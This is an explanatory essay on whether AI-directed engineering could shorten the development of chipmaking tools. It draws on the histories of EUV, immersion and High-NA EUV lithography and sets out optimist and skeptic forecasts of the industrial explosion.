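# Could AI-Directed Engineering Shorten the Development of Semiconductor Manufacturing Tools?

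## What is a semiconductor tool, and what does developing one involve?

A semiconductor tool is a machine that carries out one of the steps in making computer chips. Toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, develop and build these machines. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel buy them and install them in factories called fabs, where the machines process wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. New tools usually take years to develop. EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on today's chips, is an extreme case. It took more than two decades to develop, and ASML alone spent more than €6 billion on it over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

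Development does not seem to be getting quicker. ASML warns investors in its 2025 *Strategic report* that the cost and time of developing new products keep rising as the products grow more complex. Risk disclosures tend to be pessimistic, but ASML's yearly R&D spending did rise from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025. Some writers on AI think that large numbers of AI systems doing research could reverse the trend. This is part of their broader hypothesis of an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots make physical production grow at an accelerating rate. Skeptics, several of them from the chip industry, answer that somebody still has to build prototypes, run them for long periods and test them on real wafers.

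### What the main tools do to a wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab makes each layer with much the same sequence of steps. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, which is sensitive to light. The lithography scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a plate called a reticle. The light changes the resist chemically, so that when the wafer is baked and developed, some of the resist washes away and leaves openings. An etcher cuts the pattern into the film by removing the material under the openings, usually with reactive gases. The etcher has to stop at the right depth and leave the layers below unharmed (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the wafer to adjust how it conducts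 electricity. It then strips the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A finished chip takes 100 or more rounds of these steps, according to ASML.

Inspection and metrology tools examine the wafer without changing it. Inspection tools search for defects and contaminants, while metrology tools measure lines, films and etched shapes to check that they are the intended size, according to *Chip Manufacturing 101*, a beginner's guide from KLA, a major maker of these tools. The defects are often smaller than 10 nanometres. Toolmakers depend on these instruments as much as chipmakers do, because an engineer who changes an etcher has no other quick way to find out whether it etches better.

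The slow way to get an experiment's results is to finish the chips and test them electrically. ASML says that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, so an experiment that needs working chips can take that long too. Better inspection shortens the wait for some results. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection system, which scans with 25 beams at once, delivers some findings up to a month and a half before the final electrical tests.

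The EUV scanner comes up most often in arguments about development time. In its light source, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a near-vacuum, at a rate of 60,000 a second in the latest commercial version described in ASML's *Our business strategy*. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in older scanners. One mirror collects the light, others direct it onto the reticle, and a further set shrinks the reflected pattern fourfold and focuses it on the wafer. In the layout that *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) presented for ASML, this last set has six mirrors. Moving stages carry the reticle and the wafer through the light in step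 with each other. The machine has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. It is about the size of a double-decker bus, has more than 100,000 parts and costs up to about $400 million, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026).

### From feasibility study to volume use

Development starts with feasibility work, in which a small team asks whether the machine is physically possible and whether chipmakers would want it at the likely price. "Hyper-NA" lithography, a proposed successor to the High-NA EUV scanners that chipmakers are now introducing, is at this stage. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* places it in the 2030s. Raaijmakers reports in *Doing nothing is not an option* that ASML's systems engineers are preoccupied with logistics when they start designing a new machine from scratch,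 because an EUV scanner already fills three Boeing 747 cargo planes and its successor is larger.

Engineers next build prototypes of the subsystems, such as the light source, the optics and the stages, and test each one separately. According to Stoeldraijer and colleagues, ASML tested every material in its first pre-production EUV scanner, the NXE:3100, for the gas it releases in a vacuum, and checked the lenses with an instrument whose readings repeated to within 0.1 nanometre. A subsystem that works on a test stand can still be far from a product. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source, four times as powerful as those used when volume production began, but it expects a commercial version to take some time.

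Building the first complete machine tests whether the parts work together. ASML planned to assemble the NXE:3100 in large sections and then get its functions working one at a time: delivering the right amount of light to the reticle and the wafer, moving wafers and reticles through the machine, measuring a wafer, and scanning a reticle. Only a fully functional machine could then demonstrate the throughput, image sharpness, reliability and overlay (how accurately one layer lines up with the one beneath) that customers pay for. At this stage, a team also finds faults that no subsystem test could reveal, such as vibration from one module that disturbs another.

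Toolmakers then send early machines to customers and research institutes, well before the machines are fit for production. ASML sent its first EUV prototypes to imec, a research centre in Belgium, and to a college in Albany, New York, and the first NXE:3100 to a Samsung research site, according to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the project (Hofman, 2022). Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, told Hofman that chipmakers must also do development of their own, optimising the reticle, the resist and the chip-design software, with data from each affecting the others. He said this took them one or two generations of chips.

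Qualification is the set of tests a chipmaker uses to decide whether it can use a tool for products it sells. A tool can meet its specification before it is qualified. In 2025 ASML showed that its High-NA scanner for volume production, the EXE:5200B, met its full specification at a customer's site, and customers had by then run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines. ASML still described qualification for volume manufacturing as under way. Reuters' *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* (2026) reported that an ASML executive said in February 2026 that the machine was ready for manufacturers to start bringing into high-volume use, although chipmakers make that decision.

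The development cycle runs from the decision to develop a tool to its routine use in volume production. ASML expects High-NA to begin supporting volume production in 2027, but in 2022 it expected this to happen in 2025.

In real projects, these stages overlap, and so do generations of machines. For example, ASML had already set the main specifications of the NXE:3100's successor while the NXE:3100 was still being assembled.

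### The build-test loop

Within every stage, engineers repeat a cycle called the build-test loop. They design a change, build it, run it, measure the result and decide what to change next. Most of a tool's development consists of repeating this loop.

The EUV source shows how much progress about a year of this work can bring. In the second half of 2008, the supplier, Cymer, had a source that produced 20 watts in bursts of a thousandth of a second. By September 2009, Cymer had fitted a full-size collector mirror, added control of the light dose and found ways to deal with the tin debris. The source then produced 70 watts in bursts 400 times as long, enough to expose a full field on the wafer. With the new control running at 50 watts, the dose varied by 0.35% either way, compared with 11% without it. Stoeldraijer and colleagues calculated that the source still needed roughly double the power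 to reach the planned 60 wafers an hour. Development also continues after delivery. ASML (2008) reports that the throughput of its EUV prototypes rose tenfold after they were installed at the research institutes.

When rounds have to follow one another, the total time is roughly

$$T \approx N \times (t_{\text{design}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{measure}} + t_{\text{decide}})$$

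where *N* is the number of rounds. Take invented figures: a round lasts 20 weeks, of which design, analysis and decisions take 8. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut the round to 12 weeks and make development about 1.7 times as fast. If it also chose its experiments so well that half as many rounds sufficed, the gain would be about 3.3 times. Much of the disagreement over AI and toolmaking comes down to how large the thinking share really is, and how far better thinking can reduce *N*.

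The other terms can be hard to reduce. A collector mirror in a current EUV source typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, so testing a new one to the end of its life would take at least that long. Building has become harder too. *ASML's MBSE journey* (Roos, 2026) quotes Henning Farthmann, who leads ASML's programme to automate design and engineering, as saying that with today's hardware "you can't afford to build and test multiple protos anymore". ASML is responding by doing more of the early rounds in computer models, while changes are still cheap.

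### Development time is not production rate

The time to develop a new tool is different from the time to build another copy of an existing one, and both are different from the number of copies a toolmaker produces in a year. These three quantities can change independently. In 2022, ASML planned to raise its output of EUV machines from 40 a year to around 60, or about one every six days. Each machine takes far longer than six days to assemble, but ASML assembles many at once. Hofman reports that the main obstacle to the increase was the capacity of ASML's suppliers. Raising output would not have brought a new kind of scanner any closer. ASML also delivers some machines sooner by leaving part of the final testing to be done at the customer's fab, which shortens the wait for a copy but doesn't affect how long the design took.

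The three are linked in some ways. A factory has to build each prototype, so delays in getting parts and slow assembly lengthen the build-test loop. ASML also warns that it may have to prioritize production over R&D when demand is high, in which case a higher production rate would delay the next tool.

The question here is about development time. It matters for the growth of computing power because the number of machines is only one factor in the total:

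$$\text{computing power made per year} \approx \text{machines} \times \text{wafers per machine} \times \text{computing power per wafer}$$

Building more copies of a tool raises only the first factor, while improving the tool raises the other two. ASML's NXE:3800E scanner processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it, and ASML has been upgrading machines already in customers' fabs to reach that speed. In a fab that has enough of every other tool, the 37% increase raises output as much as 37 extra scanners for every hundred would. It raises output much less where etching or deposition is the bottleneck.

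Computing power per wafer depends in part on how small a feature the scanner can print. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest size as

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus), and *k*₁ is a factor for everything else in the process. Standard and High-NA EUV scanners use the same 13.5-nanometre light. Increasing the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 improves the resolution from 13 nanometres to 8, which in the ideal case fits about 2.6 times as many features into the same area. Adding more standard scanners would not improve their resolution, although chipmakers can get finer patterns from them by exposing a layer two or three times, which adds steps.

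New tools take time to have these effects even after delivery. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

### AI-directed engineering

AI-directed engineering means development in which AI systems do most of the design, analysis and planning, while people or machines do the physical work. It affects how long design and decisions take in the build-test loop and how many rounds are needed. Robots that polished mirrors, assembled modules or replaced worn parts would be a separate advance. They would shorten building and could also increase the number of tools made per year. Either advance could arrive without the other, though writers on the industrial explosion often assume both. A toolmaker with excellent AI engineers but no new robots would still rely on human technicians and its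 suppliers' existing factories.

Current practice does not meet the definition of AI-directed engineering. In June 2026 Arnaud Hubaux, who heads ASML's AI programme, said AI was there to augment the company's engineers. ASML (2026) reported that the engineers had explored more than 12,000 designs with AI's help. The engineers still define the problems and check the results on real machines.

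## Where does the time go when a new tool is developed?

EUV lithography has the best-documented history of any chipmaking tool, so estimates of development time rely heavily on it. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that EUV took 23 years to develop, from the founding of an American industry consortium in 1997 to 2020, when TSMC was using EUV to make its 5-nanometre generation of chips. The consortium had expected to need about seven years. Part of the overrun came from physics that nobody yet understood, a kind of problem that abundant AI researchers might solve sooner. But companies also spent years hesitating, and after they had a working machine, they spent more years making it fast and dependable.

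### EUV before ASML's first complete machine

The idea was already more than ten years old in 1997. According to Hofman, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented EUV images in 1986 to an audience he remembered as highly skeptical. Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories also met skepticism that year when they submitted a proposal to the US government. According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, the reviewers answered that silicon chips would never need features as small as a tenth of a micron. Today's EUV scanners print features about one-eighth that size.

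In the 1990s the US Department of Energy paid for a national EUV programme, then ended it in a round of budget cuts, just when the research needed more money. Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 it led a group of companies into a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the government laboratories doing the work. The funding gap seems to have caused little delay, because Intel filled it. The consortium planned about three years of research and at least three more to turn the results into a commercial tool, with a machine ready for a fab in 2004.

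ASML started its own EUV programme in 1997 and began working with EUV LLC two years later. Everyone expected the mirrors to be the hardest part. According to VerWey, the German optics maker Zeiss and a research institute made the early breakthroughs in mirror coatings in 2000, and Hofman reports that optics then quickly dropped off ASML's list of critical issues. In 2001 ASML gave a small group "modest resources" to build a prototype, which they finished in 2006.

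Those five years are a poor measure of how long the engineering had to take, because ASML chose to staff it lightly. The company had reasons to be cautious. In 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography. Nikon, then one of ASML's main rivals, put much of its effort into printing with electron beams and didn't give up until 2005. Worldwide chip sales fell 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001 and recovered slowly, which squeezed research budgets.

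Demand was also weak because engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which older scanners use. Its wavelength, 193 nanometres, is 14 times that of EUV. The industry's roadmap had called for a new kind of lithography by about 2005. EUV wasn't ready by then, but chips kept improving without it, and VerWey concludes that this made EUV research less urgent.

When EUV LLC closed in 2004, it had solved many of its original problems and built a prototype, but the machine it had promised for that year was still years away. Researchers in the mid-2000s had a long list of open problems: the power and lifetime of the light source, defect-free reticles, a way to keep reticles clean, the lifetime of the mirrors, and resists that were both sharp and sensitive enough. Since mirrors were still on the list, ASML's later account probably dates the end of that problem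 a little too early. In 2005 several researchers declared EUV "headed for failure".

### EUV after the first complete machine

Fourteen of the 23 years came after ASML shipped its first complete EUV machines, which were demonstration tools, in 2006. In 2008 the tool in Albany produced the first test chips printed with EUV across a full exposure field, and two years later ASML delivered the first NXE:3100. Jos Benschop told Hofman that "the machine basics were there" by then, but the machine was too slow for chipmakers to make money with it.

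It was slow mainly because the light source was dim. The 70 watts that Cymer reached in 2009 had come only in short bursts, while a fab needs steady power with a well-controlled dose of light. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the sources installed at customers in 2011 gave at most 10 watts of such steady, controlled power. ASML had long said that chipmakers needed 250 watts for volume production. It once expected to reach that power in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*, but did not announce it until July 2017, according to ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*.

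| Date | Source power | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | up to 10 W | NXE:3100 scanners at customers |
| 2011–2012 | 30 W | research systems |
| 2013 | 50 W | research systems |
| mid-2014 | over 40 W | first NXE:3300 scanners |
| early 2016 | 200 W | demonstration |
| July 2017 | 250 W | demonstration |

Power rose slowly because the laser had to become much stronger and the tin had to turn several times more of the laser's energy into usable light. *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021) describes how the team in San Diego tested the "pre-pulse", the weak first laser pulse that flattens the tin. The engineers struggled for nearly a month to get one millijoule of EUV light from a pulse, and a supervisor then pointed out that they would need five. At 50,000 pulses a second, five millijoules per pulse gives 250 watts.

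Later the team got stuck at 80 watts. It spent about 12 months going back to basics to work out what was effective and how each element could scale up. New data on the module that isolates the laser supplying the initial pulse led the team to a solution, and the prototype jumped to 160 watts. A second change soon took it past 200 watts. The team then spent six months on a long series of engineering adjustments. It understood the science by then, but this period was the most frustrating of all.

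Engineers spent much of that year at 80 watts trying to understand the process. ASML's Michael Lercel told IEEE Spectrum in early 2016 that progress had become dramatic because the company now understood the physics of the pre-pulse, through a mixture of modelling and experiment. Better analysis might well have produced that understanding sooner. However, Cymer had presented its first pre-pulse results in 2011, and the first customer machines to use the technique weren't running until mid-2014. In between, engineers had to add another stage of laser amplification and replace the lenses that focused the beam with mirrors, because the lenses performed badly in the heat.

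EUV machines needed to be reliable as well as have a bright source. In early 2016 the machines at chipmakers were producing wafers 70 to 80% of the time, while the target for older scanners was 95%. One cause of stoppages was the tin droplet generator. By late 2017 it ran for about 780 hours on average, or roughly a month, and the best one had lasted 2,700 hours, according to *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017). An engineer who changes the design of such a part has to wait weeks to learn whether it now lasts longer. When the industry was about to begin volume production, *Current Challenges and Opportunities for EUV Lithography* (Levinson and Brunner) still listed the machine's reliability, especially that of its source, as a main weakness, along with reticle contamination.

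Reticles and resists also took years to develop, mostly while the source was being developed. According to Fomenkov's slides, the resolution of EUV resists improved fourfold over about a decade. The pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the reticle, lagged behind the source. By November 2017 the source had reached 250 watts, but ASML had confirmed its pellicle for use only up to 140. Greg McIntyre of imec told IEEE Spectrum that rising source power had encouraged people to work on these other parts, so the delay in the source probably caused some of the delay in reticles and resists. If the source had been ready on time, reticles or resists might have held EUV up instead.

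Money ran short again in this period. Nikon left EUV in 2011 as costs rose. VerWey writes that ASML was short of cash just as customers were evaluating its first machines, and in 2012 it turned to those customers for funding. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, to buy shares in ASML and fund further EUV development. ASML then bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up development of the light source. None of the sources cited describes work stopping for lack of money in these years, though more funding might have sped it up.

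Chipmakers began ordering the NXE:3400, the first production-ready model, in batches in 2016, according to ASML's *History*. Deliveries started in 2017, and Samsung sold the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019. Volume use followed the production machine by two to three years, but chipmakers had started preparing much earlier. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that the NXE:3100 let them begin developing their processes five to seven years before machines fit for volume production existed. Benschop, who had once predicted volume production in 2006, later told a workshop that his prediction was off by 13 years.

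### Immersion lithography took about six years

Immersion lithography puts a layer of water between the scanner's last lens and the wafer. The water allows a larger numerical aperture, and so finer patterns, without changing the wavelength. Researchers at MIT proposed using pure water in 2001, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. ASML delivered a prototype in 2003, and immersion scanners came into wide use in 2007.

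ASML could move this fast because it kept most of the existing machine. The light still had a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so ASML did not have to invent a new source or build a vacuum or mirror system around it. ASML (2003) also pointed to its scanners' two wafer stages, which kept measurement dry while exposure took place under water. When the company announced its second immersion model in December 2003, it already had an order for the machine.

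ASML and its customers worked on immersion lithography in parallel. According to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor, the first immersion tools printed no finer than their dry counterparts, but chipmakers used them to adapt their processes. Meanwhile, ASML raised the numerical aperture from 0.75 in the prototype to 0.85 in the next model and 1.2 in the XT:1700i of 2006, the first immersion machine for volume production.

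Immersion's six years make its development look faster than it was, however, because the count starts in 2001 and covers only a large upgrade to a mature machine. AI Futures Project counts 30 years for deep-ultraviolet lithography as a whole, from the first research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

### High-NA EUV took ten years, or fourteen

High-NA EUV lies between these two cases. It uses the same wavelength and kind of light source as ASML's earlier EUV machines, but it needs entirely new optics. In November 2016, ASML announced that it was starting to develop these optics and promised machines in the early 2020s (ASML, 2016). It shipped the first one in 2023, so the hardware was roughly on schedule.

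Much of those seven years seems to have gone into developing the ability to make the new optics. Benschop told Hofman that they required a completely new way of manufacturing and measuring them. ASML's funding for Zeiss also suggests that production took much of the effort. Of about €760 million planned over six years, about €220 million was for research and development, and €540 million was for capital spending and other investments in the supply chain. These figures don't show how long each part took, and they leave out what Zeiss itself spent, but the project seems to have depended at least as much on production facilities as on research.

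The industry also tried to avoid another long wait for resists and reticles. From 2018, while ASML and Zeiss worked on the scanner, imec and its suppliers prepared resists, reticles and inspection methods. When ASML and imec opened a joint laboratory for chipmakers in June 2024, ASML reported that the prototype scanner had printed lines 10 nanometres wide.

Dates for volume production still slipped. By 2024, the original target of 2025 had become 2025 or 2026 (ASML, 2024). The first EXE:5200B, the production model, left the factory in July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*). In February 2026, van Gerven wrote that chipmakers would need another two to three years to bring it into volume production (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*).

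According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel was using High-NA by July 2026 for some layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. That was earlier than the 2027 date ASML had given investors. But Intel had also qualified the same layers on its standard EUV scanners, so it could fall back on a proven machine if the new one failed. TSMC intends to start volume production with High-NA in 2030, according to ASML. The development cycle, measured from 2016, took ten years if it ended with Intel's first use, and will take fourteen if it ends with TSMC's.

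In the summer of 2026, the availability of High-NA machines, the share of time in which they are fit to run, was still below target. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, gives 84% for all High-NA machines together in July, with a target of 90% for the last quarter and 93% in the longer term. Ten machines were then running at four customers. ASML was using data from them to find faults and applying repair methods from its older EUV scanners. According to ASML (2026), availability was meeting Intel's expectations by September, after more than a million wafers.

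### Etching, deposition and the EPIC Center

There is much less public information about etchers and deposition tools. Their makers usually announce a platform when it goes on sale and say little about when work on it began, so there is no timeline from decision to volume use to compare with the three lithography cases. The best available figures come from Applied Materials, which makes both kinds of tool, and they describe the industry in general.

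Applied Materials is spending $5 billion on a research site in Silicon Valley, the Equipment and Process Innovation and Commercialization (EPIC) Center, where chipmakers and suppliers are to work alongside its engineers. According to the electronics trade publication AEI, the traditional development cycle is a series of separate steps that can take 10 to 15 years. When Applied Materials announced the centre in 2023, it expected to cut the time from concept to commercial use "by several years". In a later announcement, carried in Electronics Buzz's *Applied Materials, SCREEN Partner on Advanced Wafer Cleaning Tech at EPIC Center*, the promised reduction is as much as half of the time from early research to full-scale manufacturing. Halving a 10-to-15-year cycle would save five to seven and a half years.

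These are a company's hopes for its own investment. The centre was due to be ready for operation only in 2026, according to EMSNow's *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner at the EPIC Center*, so no technology can yet have completed the whole process there. The 10 to 15 years also cover more than the development of a tool, since they run from a new idea for making chips, through the equipment and the process, to production in a fab.

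In *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center*, Applied Materials compares semiconductor research to a relay race in which one organisation does the research, another develops the equipment and process, and a third runs pilot production. It says each handoff has delayed the industry by "years at a time". The company proposes to put these groups in one place, let them work in parallel, and give chipmakers earlier access to new equipment. The first immersion scanners were developed in much this way. If the diagnosis is right, faster engineers at the toolmaker would not be enough, because their results would still wait for the next organisation to take them up.

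### Durations by stage

The table below splits the three lithography histories at the same milestones. The split is rough because stages overlap and the choice of milestone can move a boundary by a year or two. All three cases come from ASML, which also supplied much of the published history. All three also succeeded, so the table leaves out the years toolmakers spent on electron-beam and X-ray systems that they abandoned before the last milestone. AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar weakness in its own forecast, because ASML is the only company that has ever brought EUV to market.

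The last column is the least certain, because nobody has published a record of how many months engineers spent on analysis and how many on waiting for parts or test results. This uncertainty matters most for EUV between 2010 and 2017, when the team was raising the power and uptime of the source. Thinking and hardware work alternated throughout those seven years, so counting them all as thinking rather than as building and testing would reclassify 30% of EUV's 23 years. Waiting for suppliers' parts has no row of its own because the published histories rarely separate it from building.

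| Stage | Immersion | High-NA EUV | EUV | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research before the toolmaker commits to a machine | no separate date | before 2016, undated | 4 years (1997–2001) | Thinking, and deciding whether to continue |
| First complete machine | 2 years (2001–2003) | 7 years (2016–2023) | 5 years (2001–2006) | Building, above all the optics for High-NA; for EUV also hesitation |
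| From first machine to one fit for production | 3 years (2003–2006) | 2 years (2023–2025) | 11 years (2006–2017) | Thinking and building in turn, with waits for test results |
| From production machine to volume use | 1 year (2006–2007) | 1 year at Intel (2025–2026); 5 years planned at TSMC (2025–2030) | 2 to 3 years (2017–2020) | Waiting for results from wafers, and deciding |
| Total | 6 years | 10 years (Intel) or 14 (TSMC) | 22 to 23 years | |

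## What do the optimists and the skeptics claim, and where do they disagree?

Optimists and skeptics mostly argue about how many chips, fabs or robots AI could help the world build. Neither side has written much about how long a new tool would take to develop. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and their economic effects, describes this as a general weakness in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how long it would need to develop any particular technology. The group suggests picking one technology, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time. The only public example it could think of was a study of solar power.

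Both sides have made claims that are relevant to toolmaking, and they agree on more than one might expect. The best-known skeptic, for example, accepts that AI could make engineers' desk work hundreds of times faster.

### Forethought's chip-technology loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips. In the chip-technology loop, which includes tool development, AI takes over all the cognitive research work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting better chips run more and better AI.

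Forethought gives this loop a time lag of months. The lag covers only what happens after the research is done, which includes months to fit the new technology into fabs and "many months" to print a stock of new chips. It leaves out the prototypes, the first complete machine and the years of making that machine dependable, so it is not a forecast that AI could develop a new scanner in months. Even for the final step, months looks short for a new kind of scanner, since EUV needed two to three years. A commenter suggested that improvements at ASML presumably take longer than months because they often require new fabs, and Forethought agreed.

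Forethought also expects work on new tools to come late. Anyone trying to speed up AI would start with software, where results come soonest, and then move to improvements such as new Nvidia designs that existing factories can make. Slower work would become worthwhile only as these options ran out.

The argument that the loop would accelerate rests on past returns to research. According to Forethought, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar. From this it estimates a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and a 75% chance that it could in combination with software. It acknowledges that the true return would be lower, because AI would add only to the cognitive inputs, while the historical figure also includes laboratories, equipment and test wafers. It still expects each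 doubling of cognitive inputs to more than double output.

These numbers are little help in estimating how long development takes. Research can earn high returns and still be slow. The industry that earned these returns took 23 years to develop EUV. Chips kept improving in the meantime because the industry had many projects under way at once, and some of them finished.

Forethought concedes two points that skeptics often make. Chip researchers pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, so it is hard to collect as training data, and hardware experiments must be run physically, so it is hard to give an AI automatic feedback. Forethought uses both points to explain why AI will take over chip research later than software research. But physical experiments would also slow the work after AI had taken over, and the essay addresses this only briefly, suggesting that the lags might shrink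 as AI improves technology in general.

### A tenfold gain in output

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems tell human workers what to do, could raise physical output about tenfold. This figure measures output, though readers could easily mistake it for a claim about development speed. The essay, which Forethought calls a rough research note, multiplies three guesses: individual workers become about twice as productive, organisations run about three times as well, and about twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken their desk jobs. The result is 12, which the essay rounds to about 10.

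All three guesses are about how much factories and workers can make, not how soon a new design is ready. Some of the gain might carry over to toolmaking, because well-directed technicians could assemble a prototype faster, but Forethought doesn't estimate that effect.

The essay also says that some technologies might not speed up until after the industrial explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure to run experiments. If chipmaking tools are among them, robots and new laboratories would have to come first, and faster tool development would be a result of the industrial explosion rather than one of its causes.

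In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that growth could be explosive without any new technology. Damon Binder is a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and also did the solar study that Epoch AI mentions. He considers an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, can also operate robots. Today the number of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If machines could do the work, the economy could reinvest far more of its output. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that physical output would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

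His tables describe American production in 2017, two years before the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale. He expects technology to change long before resources run out, but his estimate assumes no research, so it would hold even if no toolmaker ever finished another new machine. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for the physical economy doubling every week, which is also about the growth of production. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a new scanner will take ten years.

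Binder considers the possibility that AI can't do one task in 20. He answers that workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good answer about labour, but it doesn't work for waiting time, because extra workers can't make a single lifetime test finish 20 times sooner.

### How AI might speed up the research itself

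Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of advanced AI, addresses the waiting problem more directly than the other optimists. He generally thinks a much larger economy can make more of whatever it is short of, but in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he names time as a possible exception. If an essential process needed "serial calendar time", he says, more labour and machines would not help. His examples are a crystal that needs a fixed number of days to grow, and the old observation that nine people can't have one baby in one month.

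Shulman doubts that this will hold back physical technology much. He thinks chemists and materials scientists can run a great many experiments at once, around the clock, with much better planning. He also expects simulation to replace many of them, and gives AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as an early example. Many other improvements, such as changes to software or a production line's layout, need little waiting. He says he hasn't found a good candidate for a process that would stop fast growth, and he invites people to propose some.

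Two waits in toolmaking might limit how fast development can go: the year or more it takes to wear out a collector mirror, and the months it takes to turn a wafer into finished chips. Whether they do depends on whether engineers can learn enough from shorter tests. Shulman was also asking about a broader limit, a process that would stop the whole economy from growing fast. Toolmakers could be stuck with a long wait while the rest of the economy grew.

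*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is less specific about how research would speed up. The non-profit expects AI companies to direct hundreds of millions of AI workers to work on making more chips, and considers it likely that chip production would accelerate. It concedes that digital scientists would soon be limited by their inability to interact with the physical world, and for that reason expects robotics to become very profitable. In its slower scenario, driven mostly by better chips and robots, the acceleration takes 5 to 20 years. High-NA EUV took more than five years, the low end of that range, to get from its announcement to its first delivered machine.

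The most concrete list of ways AI could help with lithography comes from AI Futures Project, in its forecast of when China will have its own scanners. Coding agents could already help today, because EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and measurement and the preparation of chip patterns also rely on software. With more powerful AI, the forecast suggests three further gains:

- Better simulation could reduce the need for physical experiments.
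- Automated laboratories could run experiments at a higher rate.
- Automated researchers could learn more from each experiment.

Better simulation and better use of results would reduce the number of build-test rounds. Automated laboratories would shorten each round or allow several to run at once.

The forecasters expect physical experiments with processes and materials to still limit much of the research, and they call the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty. Their base forecasts for Chinese EUV in commercial use, which range from 2037 to 2044, do not account for AI. China's task should also be easier to speed up than ASML's was, because Chinese engineers know which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers do not need to repeat that step.

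### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The best-known skeptical estimate comes from an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer supposes that, starting tomorrow, AI can do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. Even with capable humanoid robots as well, the engineer thinks chip output would grow only 20 to 30% faster over the next two to three years than it otherwise would.

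The percentage applies to the growth rate, so chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%, and output of the most advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2% instead of 14%. After three years the world would be making about 4 to 6% more chips than without AGI, and about 8 to 11% more of the most advanced ones.

The engineer thinks AI might help process, equipment and yield engineers do their desk work 100 to 1,000 times faster. The remaining delays are physical. ASML depends on specialised suppliers with limits of their own. A wafer can take months to go through a fab. Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, has historically taken one to two years on a leading-edge process, because engineers have to run wafers through thousands of steps, study the failures, adjust something and run more. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab is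 running a thousand wafers a day, so test wafers won't reveal them. Others appear only after new equipment has run for weeks or months.

The engineer doesn't think robots would make much difference here. Leading-edge fabs have already automated nearly everything except maintenance and repair, and purpose-built machines do the repetitive work better than a humanoid could.

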